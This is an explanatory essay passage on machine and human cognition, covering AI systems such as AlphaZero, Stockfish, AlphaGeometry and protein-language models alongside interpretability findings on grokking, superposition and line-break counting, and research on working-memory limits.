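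The simplest way to connect a language model to a protein network is to let it call a structure predictor as a tool. The model then receives a finished structure, but the article argues that atomic detail is lost in the process. Another way is to attach the protein network directly to the language model. *ProtTeX* (2025) describes one such system, BioMedGPT, which learned to describe proteins in words from millions of questions and answers, but adds that attached networks are hard to train well.

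More recent systems put proteins and words into the same model. In *AMix-2*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call protein a "native modality" for language models. FriendliAI explains that BioMatrix turns the structures of proteins and small molecules into tokens, so one model can read and write them along with text.

Tetra-1 Preview, which the Chinese start-up SimpleX released in November 2026, comes closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind. It alternates between reasoning in words and building a structure, then checks the structure and revises it. On the least familiar cases in Runs N' Poses, it succeeded 53.1% of the time, about twice as often as AlphaFold 3 or Claude Opus 5.5 working with scientific tools.

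In one demonstration, SimpleX gave Tetra-1 the sequence of PTP1B, a protein involved in diabetes, and a sentence saying that a hidden pocket opens when an inhibitor binds and shuts the enzyme down from a distance. AlphaFold 3 usually predicts PTP1B with this pocket closed. Tetra-1 produced the open form in four rounds, and its structure closely matched the experimental one. It also predicted the protein RfaH's change from spirals to a barrel.

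These demonstrations are weaker evidence than they seem, because biologists have written a great deal about both proteins. A language model could have read about the hidden pocket and reproduced it from memory. The benchmark score is better evidence of ability on new cases, but it doesn't show that the ability came from reasoning in words. Tetra-1 may contain a better structure predictor, and NovaAtom-Lite, which isn't described as reasoning in words, also beat IsoDDE.

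SimpleX could separate these explanations by running Tetra-1 without written reasoning, and by testing it on proteins whose second shape nobody had published when its training ended. If the reasoning helped on those proteins, and helped less when Tetra-1 received finished structures from an outside tool, that would be good evidence that a mind benefits from having the faculty built in.

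## Must superhuman intuition be designed, or can it be learned?

Superhuman intuition can be learned. In chess and Go, programs that learned from practice have beaten programs built around human knowledge, and general language models have caught up with a specialized program in olympiad geometry. But every learner needs some built-in assumptions, and well-chosen ones still help when examples are scarce, when a domain has exact symmetries, or when each judgment has to use little computation.

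### The bitter lesson

Many early AI researchers tried to put experts' knowledge into programs by hand. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that natural selection must have given people many specialized mechanisms, because a learner with no built-in assumptions would face far too many possibilities. Researchers in geometric deep learning design neural networks around the symmetries of a domain, such as the rotations of a molecule.

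By contrast, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) against building human knowledge into AI systems. In his view, 70 years of AI research had repeatedly followed the same pattern. Building in researchers' knowledge helps at first, but as computation becomes much cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, overtake the hand-built systems. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concluded that "building in how we think we think" fails in the end.

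Some of his examples, however, also rely on knowledge that people built in. He credits Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to massive search, but Deep Blue also judged positions by features that human experts had chosen. He also grants that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image. This builds in the assumption that an edge looks the same wherever it appears.

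Sutton objects to building in researchers' ideas about a domain, not to all innate structure. Evolution produced whatever modules people have through its own very long search. Cosmides and Tooby could therefore be right about people even if Sutton is right about how to build AI.

### What a learner has to assume

Suppose a lamp has two switches. It is off when both are down and on when only one is up. If it is wired like a staircase light, where flipping either switch always changes the light, it will be off when both are up. In another possible circuit, it would stay on. If the two circuits are equally common, nobody can do better than guess. But if the lamp is on a staircase, someone who knows how staircases are wired will say "off" and usually be right.

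That person is relying on an inductive bias, an assumption that favours some solutions over others before the learner has seen the data. In 1996 David Wolpert proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which extends the lamp problem to all learners. Averaged over every possible yes-or-no problem, any learner gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that Wolpert's theorem doesn't mean each domain needs its own specially designed learner, though people often read it that way. Wolpert's average gives every possible problem equal weight, and nearly all possible problems are random noise with nothing to learn. For example, at most one in 512 strings of zeros and ones of a given length can be shortened by ten digits or more. Real data can usually be compressed a great deal,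 so a general preference for simple patterns can work in many domains.

Goldblum and colleagues tested this by rearranging tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images. Networks designed for images learned from these tables even though the data had no spatial structure. The researchers also found that GPT-3 was biased towards simple number sequences, and that the bias was stronger in larger versions.

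The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs some bias, but not that it needs a different one for each domain. A learner with a general bias can still need more data than one with a specific bias. Someone who only prefers simple rules might guess that the lamp is on whenever any switch is up. They would have to try the fourth combination to discover their mistake, while the person who knows about staircases could predict the result without trying it.

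### Judging a chess position

A chess program can't search every game to its end, so it has to judge the positions where it stops. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the leading program, Stockfish, did this at the time. It scored each position on many hand-chosen features, such as pawn structure and the safety of the king, and added up the scores. For example, a pawn might be worth 1, a knight 3 and having both bishops 0.5. A player who is a knight ahead and two pawns behind, and is the only one with both bishops, would then be ahead by 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5.

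Silver and colleagues replaced this sum with a large neural network in their program, AlphaZero. The network takes in a position and estimates both the likely result and which moves are worth considering. It started with random settings and learned from 44 million games against itself, which took nine hours on thousands of specialized chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The match shows that a program can learn to judge positions well enough to need far less search. It doesn't show which program would make better use of the same computing power, because the two ran on very different hardware.

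AlphaZero's designers still gave it the rules, a network shaped like the board, counters for things such as repeated positions, and a general method of searching through moves. They did not use the symmetries of Go, whereas its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had used all eight equivalent versions of each position, produced by rotating and reflecting the board. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

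McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that AlphaZero's network had also acquired many concepts that human players use, although it had never seen a human game. But learned concepts needn't stay close to ours. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50% to 65% from the deeper layers that account for its better play.

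In 2020, Stockfish's developers combined learned judgment with fast search by adding a network with only four layers, small enough to run on an ordinary processor. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update much of its previous calculation instead of starting again. According to *Chess AI* (2021), the network took about twice as long as the old formula to judge a position, but its judgments were good enough to make up for the lost speed. It had learned to predict, without searching, the score that a moderately deep search with the old formula would produce.

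The developers removed the hand-written formula from the code in August 2023. By then, according to notes copied on Lichess, it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, a gap at which the stronger player scores about 80% of the points. But the developers have since put some chess knowledge back. In 2026, Stockfish 18 added "Threat Inputs" to the network, which directly encode which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 removed redundant threat inputs and added features for pairs of pawns. The two releases gained up to 46 and 44 Elo points respectively, though both also included other improvements.

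| Program | How it judges positions | What its designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | weighted sum | chess features and a search full of chess-specific shortcuts |
| AlphaZero | large network that learned from its own games | rules, board-shaped network and general search |
| Stockfish 12 | mainly a small network that learned from search results | pieces' positions relative to the kings, and chess-specific search |
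| Stockfish 18 | small network that learned from another program's judgments | similar inputs plus threats, and chess-specific search |

The other program in the last row is Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish's small network was trained on Leela's evaluations of more than 100 billion positions. A large network can compute threats itself, but Stockfish can examine over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, which leaves very little time for each. Its small network is therefore given the threats directly, so it doesn't have to compute them.

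Stockfish has remained the strongest program in major tournaments, often with Leela as runner-up. No current top program judges positions with a hand-written formula, which supports Sutton on that point. Chess gives less support to the idea that designers should leave out everything they know about a domain.

### A geometry specialist and the generalists

Google DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry, a program for olympiad geometry, in January 2024. Its symbolic engine derives everything that follows from the facts in a diagram. If that doesn't produce a proof, a small language model suggests a new point or line. For example, to prove that the base angles of a triangle with two equal sides are equal, it can add the midpoint of the base. This splits the triangle into two triangles with matching sides, and the engine can finish the proof. The designers supplied the geometric language and the deduction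 rules, while the language model learned what to add from 100 million computer-generated examples. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the previous best program.

AlphaGeometry 2 took 19 seconds to solve the geometry problem at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problem into the system's formal language. Together with AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

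A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI language model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. Each solved five of the six problems, including the geometry problem, without a special geometry engine.

This is good evidence that a general learner doesn't need a hand-built faculty for geometry. It isn't evidence that human knowledge no longer matters, because these models had learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics, and Google also gave Gemini some general hints about olympiad problems. The specialist was very fast and needed a much smaller model, so a designer who wanted only geometry proofs might reasonably choose it.

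### Does built-in symmetry help at large scale?

Comparisons between famous programs can't isolate the effect of built-in structure, because the programs differ in too many ways. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment, training networks to predict how solid objects would move as they fell and collided. If you rotate the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, the correct prediction rotates with it. One network was equivariant, meaning its design guaranteed that its predictions would rotate this way, while the other was an ordinary transformer that had to learn the rule.

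With few examples, the equivariant network did much better than the ordinary one. But the ordinary network caught up when Brehmer and colleagues added randomly rotated copies of the examples and trained it for thousands of passes through the data. So designers can put a symmetry into the training data instead of the network, as the developers of AlphaFold 3 did.

With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network, which has the symmetry built in, still had about half the error of the ordinary one at every computing budget. According to the trend Brehmer and colleagues fitted, the ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

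The advantage may be smaller in practice. These budgets count arithmetic operations, and networks with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant network's software was less efficient. The largest budget was also about a million times smaller than that of the biggest language models of the time. Even the "ordinary" network had some built-in physics, because its design kept each object rigid, which substantially improved its predictions.

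Other studies give mixed results. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that a network's size, training data and training method can matter more than its design in how well it learns a symmetry. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes a small experiment with a method for estimating averages over complicated probability distributions. Building in the assumption that scale doesn't matter helped the method on new types of problem but made it somewhat worse on the type it was trained on, possibly because scale was informative in the training problems, just as size can help an animal detector tell horses from cats.

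### How a language model senses the end of a line

General training can also produce specialized structure that nobody planned. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens, without labels for their lengths.

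In one example, each line can hold 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the element were tin, the line would reach only 46 characters and the word would fit.

The model estimates the count with attention heads, the parts of the network that let a token collect information from earlier ones. Several heads in the first layer estimate how many tokens have appeared since the last line break, multiply by an average length of about four characters, and adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

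The model represents the count as a position along a curve, or one-dimensional manifold, that twists through six dimensions of its internal numbers. Gurnee and colleagues described the curve well with just ten features, each active over a range of counts, much as a place cell is active when an animal is in one part of a room.

The curve makes it easy to compare the count with the width of the line. In a simplified version, an arrow turns two degrees for each character. At a count of 42, the arrow is at 84 degrees, and a second arrow, for a line width of 50, is at 100 degrees. An attention head responds most strongly when two arrows line up. If it first turns the count's arrow forward by 16 degrees, it will respond most strongly when eight characters remain, whatever the width of the line. With a single number for each quantity, the head could only multiply 42 by 50. That product keeps growing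 as the count rises, so it has no peak near the end of the line.

The curve that represents the character count twists, which spreads neighbouring counts further apart. On a plain circle, they would point in almost the same direction and be hard to distinguish. The model also uses several attention heads that turn the curve by different amounts. One head alone would respond similarly with 5 and with 17 characters left, but together the heads can tell the two counts apart. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

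Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses this curve. Replacing its internal numbers for 42 characters with those for another count changed whether it broke the line. They also inserted the symbols "@@", which mark the start of a section in files that list changes to code, into ordinary text. This diverted the attention of some heads and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. It also affected the model's answers when it was asked to compare the lengths of two lines, which suggests that the model can use the estimate for other tasks too.

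This mechanism resembles a native representation in that it works in parallel, without written reasoning, and for many texts and line widths. However, line length is only one quantity, and it matters in much of the training text.

A follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), suggests that designers should be careful about imposing such a structure even after discovering it. The paper compares two ways of training a language model to break lines. Training on the task itself left an average error of 4.6 characters. Training the model's internal numbers to follow an ideal spiral left an average error of 7.3 characters, even though the numbers then matched the spiral more closely. The structure that helps with the task is apparently not quite the ideal spiral that people saw in it.

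### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If machines learn structure that nobody designed, people may be able to learn some of it from the machines. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a chess position with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction in its neural network's activations that separated them. Each such direction was a possible concept. A concept was kept if an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't know it but could learn it from examples, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

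One concept was to provoke a small weakness and exploit it later. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead moved it two squares further, tempting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn. AlphaZero then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen, but the pawn move had weakened the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen several moves later.

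Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters went from 25% to 47% correct. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample was small and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped test this.

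Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they had plenty of time to think about each puzzle, so the study doesn't show that they came to see the right move at a glance. It also doesn't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows, since Schut and colleagues had selected concepts that seemed teachable. Still, by studying examples, the grandmasters probably learned something that the researchers themselves found hard to put into words.

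### When to build structure in

Whether superhuman intuition can be learned depends mostly on how much data is available. AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed, and the rules of each game determined who had won. A designer of a codic cortex could similarly generate huge numbers of programs and run them. Experimental data on how drugs attach to proteins are much harder to get, so built-in representations of chemistry should be more valuable there.

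A built-in symmetry should also be exact or nearly exact, as with rotating a molecule or renaming a program's variables. Building it in is more attractive when the network must be small or fast, as in Stockfish. With a large budget, it may be simpler to let a general network learn the symmetry from altered copies of the training examples.

Designers are less able to build in an intuition when they don't know which structure matters. No one can write a complete rule for recognizing that two programs do the same job, and AlphaZero learned when to sacrifice its queen without being given a rule for it. Much of what would make an intuition superhuman is likely to be like this, so a machine will probably have to learn it, even if people design the learning system.

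## Does a better mind need better representations or more capacity?

A better mind probably needs both better representations and more capacity. Within one domain, a better representation can help more than any realistic increase in capacity. But capacity limits how many representations a mind can learn and how many things it can relate at once, so capacity matters more for a mind that is supposed to be superior in many domains.

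### Turning a sequence of sounds

In a series of online experiments, people saw or heard sequences of four items and learned to sort the sequences into three categories. The items varied in two features, such as colour and spikiness for shapes, or pitch and wobble speed for sounds. The changes from one item to the next determined the sequence's category.

Each feature has four levels, so the shapes fit on a four-by-four grid, where colour varies from left to right and spikiness from bottom to top. The rows below show a sequence and the same sequence after a quarter turn on the grid.

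```
                colour        spikiness
original        1  2  1  2    1  2  2  1
turned          2  1  1  2    1  2  1  2
```

Both sequences trace the same figure on the grid, following one diagonal of a small square, then a side, then the other diagonal. But someone who follows only the colours sees them alternate in the original and not in the turned version.

People practiced with unturned sequences and then had to sort turned ones without feedback. The researchers inferred from their answers whether each person used one feature or both. When the items were screen positions, 35 of the 41 people who weren't just guessing used both features, so they recognized turned patterns. None of the 26 did so with sounds, nor any of the 38 with shapes.

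Other people first learned to match each sound or shape to a position on the screen, and practiced unrotated patterns of positions. The next day, working with the sounds or shapes alone, they practiced with some sequences rotated by 90 degrees and were tested on rotations of 180 and 270 degrees. This time, 16 of 32 people used both dimensions with sounds, and 22 of 30 did with shapes. In a comparison group that had matched sounds to shapes instead of positions, only 1 of 30 did.

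The training is unlikely to have enlarged anyone's working memory, so the change of representation probably explains the result. Better attention doesn't explain it, because most people in the comparison groups matched sounds to shapes too accurately to have been following just one feature.

However, the participants used the faculty they already had for physical space rather than acquiring a new one, as Ann does when somebody draws the magic square. This works for two features, but people have no ready-made faculty for ten-dimensional space. The map may also have worked partly by saving memory, if a position counts as one item while a pitch and a wobble count as two.

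### From memorizing to adding angles

Neural networks make a cleaner test because researchers can keep a network's size fixed while its representation changes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small network that Neel Nanda trained to add modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13.

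There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on some of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, so it had apparently memorized the answers. After much more training, it began to get the other sums right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

The network had learned to add angles. A clock face shows how this works for 5 + 9 modulo 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 5 is a turn of 150 degrees and 9 is a turn of 270. Together they make 420 degrees, one full turn plus 60, so the hand points to 2.

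The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with rules from school trigonometry:

```
cos(150° + 270°) = cos 150° × cos 270° − sin 150° × sin 270°
                 = (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5
sin(150° + 270°) = sin 150° × cos 270° + cos 150° × sin 270°
                 = (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87
```

An angle of 60 degrees has a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87. The real network uses several clocks that turn at different speeds, which makes it easier to tell neighbouring numbers apart. Some networks learn a different method, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls the "Pizza" algorithm.

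The network probably stopped memorizing because of weight decay, a training penalty on large internal settings. A memorized table needs more of these settings for each new sum, while the same clocks work for every sum. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this explanation correctly predicted that a network could go back to memorizing. This can happen if further training includes so few sums that memorizing them incurs a smaller penalty than keeping the clocks.

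Grokking is good evidence that representation matters, since the network improved without growing. The penalty on large weights even pushed it to use less of its capacity. But the network was learning modular addition, which follows one short rule, and few domains are that simple.

### How language models add

Large language models also seem to use clocks to add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three medium-sized models represent a number by its position along a line and on circles with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. On the circle with ten steps, each step is 36 degrees, so a model adds 6 and 8 by combining turns of 216 and 288 degrees. The result is 144 degrees, or four steps, past a full turn, so the last digit is 4. The position on the line helps the model distinguish 14 from 4 or 24.

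One of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, also represents the months as a circle, which would be ideal for finding the month six months after August. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model doesn't use the circle for this calculation. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same 28 artificial neurons it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February.

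Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one problem to another. When they copied the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the other direction, it tended to answer "14".

The model got 82% of the month questions right when the interval was a year or less. Most of its errors came when the answer ran past December, a case the month circle would handle automatically. So a mind can contain a representation that suits a problem perfectly and still solve the problem another way. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) likewise reports that language models with similar number representations can function in fundamentally different ways.

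### Four chunks and five variables

In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed many kinds of memory experiment and concluded that adults can hold about four chunks in mind at once. Others put the number closer to seven. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) tested whether the difference depends on how long people see the items. People seemed to remember more coloured squares when they saw them for five seconds rather than 120 milliseconds, probably because they had time to group them. The researchers also suggest that the procedure for doing the task takes up one unit of capacity, which some estimates leave out.

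Relating things is harder than remembering them. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) reports experiments in which people made more errors as lists of words got longer. Their wrong answers were usually other words from the same list, so they remembered the words but confused which went where.

*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) describes a test by Graeme Halford and colleagues of how many variables people can relate at once. Thirty academics looked at graphs and completed sentences about how invented variables interacted. In a two-way interaction, the effect of a fertilizer might depend on the soil, while in a three-way interaction, how much the soil matters might depend on the rainfall.

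*How many variables can humans process?* (2005) reports that people were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. One participant said, "I kept losing information." In a University of Queensland statement (2005), Halford warned that people who exceed their limit may switch to a simplified version of a task and make the wrong decision.

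The four-variable limit applies to deliberate reasoning about unfamiliar material. Recognizing a face depends on far more variables, and people do it without effort. Halford chose unfamiliar problems, which kept people from using chunks they already had.

Nobody can double a person's working memory, so the closest test is to compare people whose capacities differ. People with a larger capacity tend to be better at solving new problems, and one explanation is that capacity causes the advantage. *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands* argues that such items cannot test this explanation directly. The paper traces the idea to an analysis of pattern puzzles by Carpenter and colleagues, who found that the best solvers could both keep more goals in mind and discover more abstract relations. Discovering an abstract relation may depend as much on representation as on capacity.

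### More features than dimensions

Researchers can easily increase a neural network's capacity by making it wider, which gives it more internal numbers, or dimensions. A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose a network has only two dimensions but has to record whether a text is in French, whether it mentions a dog and whether it asks a question. It can give each feature an arrow in a plane, with 120 degrees between arrows. To read a feature, a later layer measures how far the network's internal state points along that feature's arrow. For an English statement about a dog, the reading is 1 for "dog" and −0.5 for the other two. If the network treats negative readings as zero, it gets the right answer.

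If the text is in French and mentions a dog, each of those arrows reduces the other's reading to 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few features occur together. But *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that overlap can also help when features regularly occur together, as "December" and "snow" might.

A wider network has more room between the arrows. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that interference, measured as the square of the overlap, falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. Four families of open language models fitted this pattern. In the example with three arrows, the overlap is 0.5. With a great many arrows, a typical overlap is about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions and about half that in 4,000.

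Adding capacity by widening a network can also make its representation richer. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that a narrow toy network represents some features and drops others, but beyond a critical width it represents them all.

This is weaker evidence about large models than about toy ones. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the scaling results for language models concern the final step, which turns the internal state into words. They also note that computing new features can take considerably more width than storing features. A larger model may also have more to store, because the number of features seems to grow with model size, according to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025).

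### What chunking can and can't do

Chunking lets a mind save capacity by improving its representation. Someone who has to remember the digits 101110010111 can split them into threes and replace each group with a number from 0 to 7. The groups 101, 110, 010 and 111 become 5, 6, 2 and 7. The person then has four items to remember instead of twelve, with no increase in working memory.

In principle, a person can repeat this at higher levels. With room for four chunks of four elements each, they can think about 16 elements. If those 16 become a single chunk, they can think about 64 by holding four chunks of that size.

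But chunking works only if the problem divides into chunks that capture the important relations. Sixteen elements form 120 pairs. If the elements are split into four groups of four, only 24 pairs lie within a group, and the other 96 connect different groups. Someone who thinks in chunks will miss any important relation among those 96 unless the chunks reflect it. They could regroup the elements, but they would first have to suspect that a different grouping was better.

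A better representation therefore frees capacity, but capacity still limits how many chunks a mind can relate at once. A mind that could relate 16 elements directly wouldn't need to find the right way to group them first.

### Representation is what matters

The best argument for this view is that some problems become trivial in the right form. Suppose you remove two opposite corners from a chessboard and want to know whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. You could try placements for a very long time. But a domino always covers one white square and one black one, and opposite corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover them. The argument is just as short for a board with a million squares on each side.

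Greater capacity often helps much less than better representations. If a mind has to consider every combination of several yes-or-no variables, doubling its capacity lets it handle just one more variable. Multiplying its capacity by a thousand lets it handle about ten more.

However, a trick with coloured squares doesn't help with chemistry. A mind with an equally good representation for every domain would have to store and use all of them, and chess masters need an enormous store of chunks for chess alone.

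### Capacity is what matters

Unlike a special representation, extra capacity could help in any domain, including ones nobody has thought of yet. *Draft/WIP*, an online essay, proposes that people can invent a new concept only if they can hold all its parts in mind at once. Whiteboards help, but some ideas might have too many parts for any human to invent. Sotala suggests that more parallel processing could act like a larger working memory and let a mind consider more in each decision. He also notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among people and across species.

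These correlations are hard to interpret, because a larger brain may also have better representations. The limits of working memory might even be a side effect of good representations. Frankland, Webb and Cohen argue in *No Coincidence, George* that human minds generalize efficiently but can process less at once as a result. A mind that uses the same representation of "red" for every object can apply what it learns about red things widely. But if it thinks about a red square and a blue circle together, it has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape, and may mix them up. Oberauer's participants made this sort of error with words.

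Machines may be able to avoid part of this trade-off. A language model can apply what it has learned to thousands of tokens at once, though it still has to work out how the tokens relate to each other.

### Capacity produces representations

One view is that a mind with enough capacity will find the representations it needs, so the question of whether representation or capacity matters more is partly misleading. The toy networks that represented more features as they got wider support this view, and so does the pattern behind Sutton's "Bitter Lesson".

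Grokking shows that capacity isn't enough. The network had room for the clocks from the start, but used it to memorize answers until continued training and the penalty on large settings made the clocks a better solution. Extra memory can also be hard to use. In *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank use computer models to investigate whether people are limited by the difficulty of learning to manage working memory as well as by the structure of their brains.

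Capacity produces good representations only if the mind also has suitable examples and a reason to prefer general solutions. With those conditions, this account seems the best description of how today's AI systems got their intuitions. Representation still matters, since a large network that only memorized its examples would be much less useful than a small one that had learned the rule.

### There is no difference in kind

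Some apparent leaps are gradual. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), two measures of a network's internal mechanism improved continuously before its accuracy on new sums suddenly rose. Interference between features also falls smoothly as a network gets wider. Someone who accepts Deutsch's argument that people are already universal thinkers could conclude that minds differ only in degree.

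But a gradual change can still give a mind something it completely lacked. If a narrow network has no arrow for a feature, later layers can't use that feature, however well they work. Widening the network a little at a time will eventually add the arrow, and the network can then make a distinction it couldn't make before.

### What should "qualitative" mean?

People who disagree about whether a mind could be qualitatively superior often have different standards for "qualitative". The interaction problems show how much the answer depends on the standard.

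Five variables with two options each give 32 results, and someone can calculate the five-way interaction by repeated subtraction. Sixteen subtractions show how much the first variable matters in each situation, eight more show how the second variable changes that effect, and so on, for a total of 31. At ten seconds each, this takes about five minutes on paper. Halford's participants couldn't solve such problems in their heads, but a mind that saw the answer at once would have an advantage only in speed over a person working on paper.

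Each extra variable roughly doubles the work. With 20 variables, the subtractions would take four months without a break, and with 30 they would take 340 years. A person with a pencil could not in practice reach the answer for 30 variables, though a computer could find it in seconds. So any claim that something is beyond people in practice should specify how much time they have and which tools they can use.

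Something is unreachable in principle for a mind if no amount of time, paper or computing would be enough. Algebra may be unreachable in this sense for chimpanzees, since a chimpanzee with unlimited paper would still not learn it. It is hard to find anything that a machine could do but that is unreachable in principle for people. The best-known proofs of impossibility, such as Turing's, apply to machines as well.

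Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence requires only that people can't do the tasks in practice. That standard is reasonable because small differences in speed can add up over a long chain of thought. If an idea depends on a thousand five-way interactions, each of which suggests what to examine next, a person with paper needs about 86 hours of uninterrupted arithmetic to reach it. A mind that sees each interaction in half a second needs about eight minutes. The person could reach the idea in principle, but would probably give up or follow an easier line of thought long before finishing.
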